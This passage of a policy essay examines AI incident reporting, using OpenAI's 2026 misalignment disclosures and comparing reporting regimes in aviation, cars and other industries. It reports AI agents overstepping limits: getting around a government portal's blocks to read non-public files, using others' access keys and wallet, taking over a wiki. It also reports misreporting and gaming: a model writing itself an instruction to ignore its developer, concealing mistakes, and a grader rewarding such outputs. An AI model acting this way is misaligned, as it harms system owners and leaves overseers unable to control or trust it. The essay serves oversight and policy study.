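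Organizations other than the developer detect some failures. Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI about it, and two outside testing partners found further incidents that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August. But the victim of a quiet intrusion may not notice it, and then the only useful record is in the developer's logs.

### The cases OpenAI published

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. In a statement included in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it added that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting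 misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with six cases. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. Any employee can now flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a little more investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, although they include those that affect people outside the company, who most need to know about them.

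Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's page listed 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one case that OpenAI marked "critical", an unreleased model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. A second AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct, which matters because a model in training tends to repeat whatever its grader rewards.

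| Event in 2026 | Happened | OpenAI found it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used other people's access keys to look for revenue data | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September |
| Agent entered an Australian government portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Model made a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Model wrote itself an instruction to ignore its developer | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September |

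OpenAI says it has responded to the cases by cutting off models from the live internet during training and evaluation and by extending its monitoring to all of those runs. Better monitoring will probably raise the number of cases OpenAI finds, as better crash detection did for Tesla.

The published cases are a poor guide to the total. OpenAI says they do not show how often misalignment occurs, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. In November, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents, of which 28 had been disclosed, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the rest. Subtracting one figure from the other does not give an exact count of similar hidden events, because some published cases,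 such as models concealing mistakes, are not obviously losses of control. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI company has found, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

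### Why Australia heard only in September

The Australian case began as an internal test in which OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, repeatedly blocked the model, but the model got around the blocks. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

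Documents that a minister released to parliament in November show that the breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time, and that OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. Up to 54 days therefore passed before the company knew. Australian security agencies had not noticed anything.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". That is a good reason to delay a public report, but a weak reason not to warn the portal's owner. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the weakness five days after OpenAI sent its email.

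OpenAI sent the email on 10 September to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and were used to finding hoaxes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard the news nine days after it was sent. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported that ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

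In the United States, companies must report serious crashes within five days of first notice. A similar deadline would have brought the email forward from 10 September to 17 August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, because the five days under the crash order also start only when the company learns of the incident. Only a duty to monitor would have shortened that part.

### Laws, databases and agreements in late 2026

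No American reporting law clearly covered the breach. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune in September that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events like these.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority. Nearly every kind of incident on the law's list involves death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and that counts only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

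The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it: two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The five-day category comes closest to covering what OpenAI's agents did.

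Public databases have no such thresholds, but they depend on what somebody has already made public. The AI Incident Database and two similar projects collect submissions from volunteers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the news and uses AI to write and classify entries. One of its entries, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), states both that agents breached other companies and that none left OpenAI's network. Both may be true if the agents accessed the other companies' systems while still running on OpenAI's computers, but an engineer would need the original logs to learn anything from the incident.

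Counts from incident databases are misleading because they depend on how much developers report as well as how often incidents occur. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents in its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more of the incidents simply because it documented more of its own.

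METR's collection also contains two incidents that companies shared anonymously. Here METR acts, on a very small scale, like the trusted third party that carmakers and airlines use. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also agreed to share information directly with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much it covers. The White House later organised a non-binding agreement that commits major developers to responsible development.

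### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim wanted to know which design would suit AI. They compared American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and described each system by seven choices. Here the same seven choices describe three systems that bear on AI agents:

| Choice | US crash order | Aviation reports to NASA | OpenAI's framework |
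|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Finding defects and enforcing the law | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies to their regulator | Individuals to an agency that cannot punish them | Employees to the company's safety staff |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety and some security |
| How far events went | Harm | Mainly hazards and near misses | Anything from odd behaviour to harm |
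| Duty to report | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Company named | Removed | Company named |
| What follows | Publication, investigation, recall | Alerts, anonymous database | Publication of selected cases |

Few reporting systems work well for both learning from incidents and punishing them, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need several systems, with compulsory reports of severe harm going to a regulator and voluntary reports of less serious events going elsewhere.

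One argument for collecting near misses is that there are so many of them. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The ratio for AI is unknown, but few of OpenAI's published cases seem to have caused lasting damage, so a reporting system limited to deaths and injuries would have missed nearly all of them.

After an incident is reported in a mature industry, investigators classify it, look for its causes, make changes and check whether they worked. AI has no agreed way to classify or investigate incidents yet. Splitting reporting duties among many agencies would make this work harder, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

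Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting and did not weigh costs against benefits. Their comparison is a good source of designs for reporting systems, but it can't show that reporting made those industries safer.

### Crash reports and aviation reports as models for AI

Compulsory reporting is probably the practice that carries over best to general-purpose AI. The strongest evidence for it comes from data breaches, which are more like an intrusion by an AI agent than car crashes are. When US states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, according to a study cited by Wei and Heim. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Closing that loophole was associated with a 13.1% fall in complaints.

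A reporting trigger worded as "misalignment" or "loss of control" leaves the developer to judge its own case, as OpenAI did with the German wiki. A trigger such as "an agent entered a system without its owner's permission" is much easier to check. A brief first report, with details to follow, would let the system's owner act while the developer investigates.

NHTSA dropped duplicate crash reports with little loss, but duplicates would be more useful for AI because the evidence is scattered. The FAA's database of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife is a precedent. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of its reports and added information to another 7% that had already come from other sources. A single national contact point would have served Australia better than a public mailbox. The US Coast Guard runs such a contact point for several kinds of accident and passes each report to the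 right agency.

Aviation's confidential reporting is harder to copy. When American railways tried, with NASA again receiving the reports, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes. As with autonomous cars, the reports would have to come from staff such as engineers. OpenAI's framework lets employees report internally, but the company decides what to publish, and California accuses it of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. An outside body with no power to punish would be worth trying as a place for individual engineers to report, even if few companies joined.

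Unlike carmakers, AI developers can turn an incident into a test without a track, a dummy or a model of the traffic. After noticing a few odd sessions, OpenAI's researchers measured a gap between matched tasks and found no such gap in the previous model. Other developers could run the same tasks on their own models if OpenAI shared them privately. Publishing the tasks would be riskier, because future models might learn the test from their training data.
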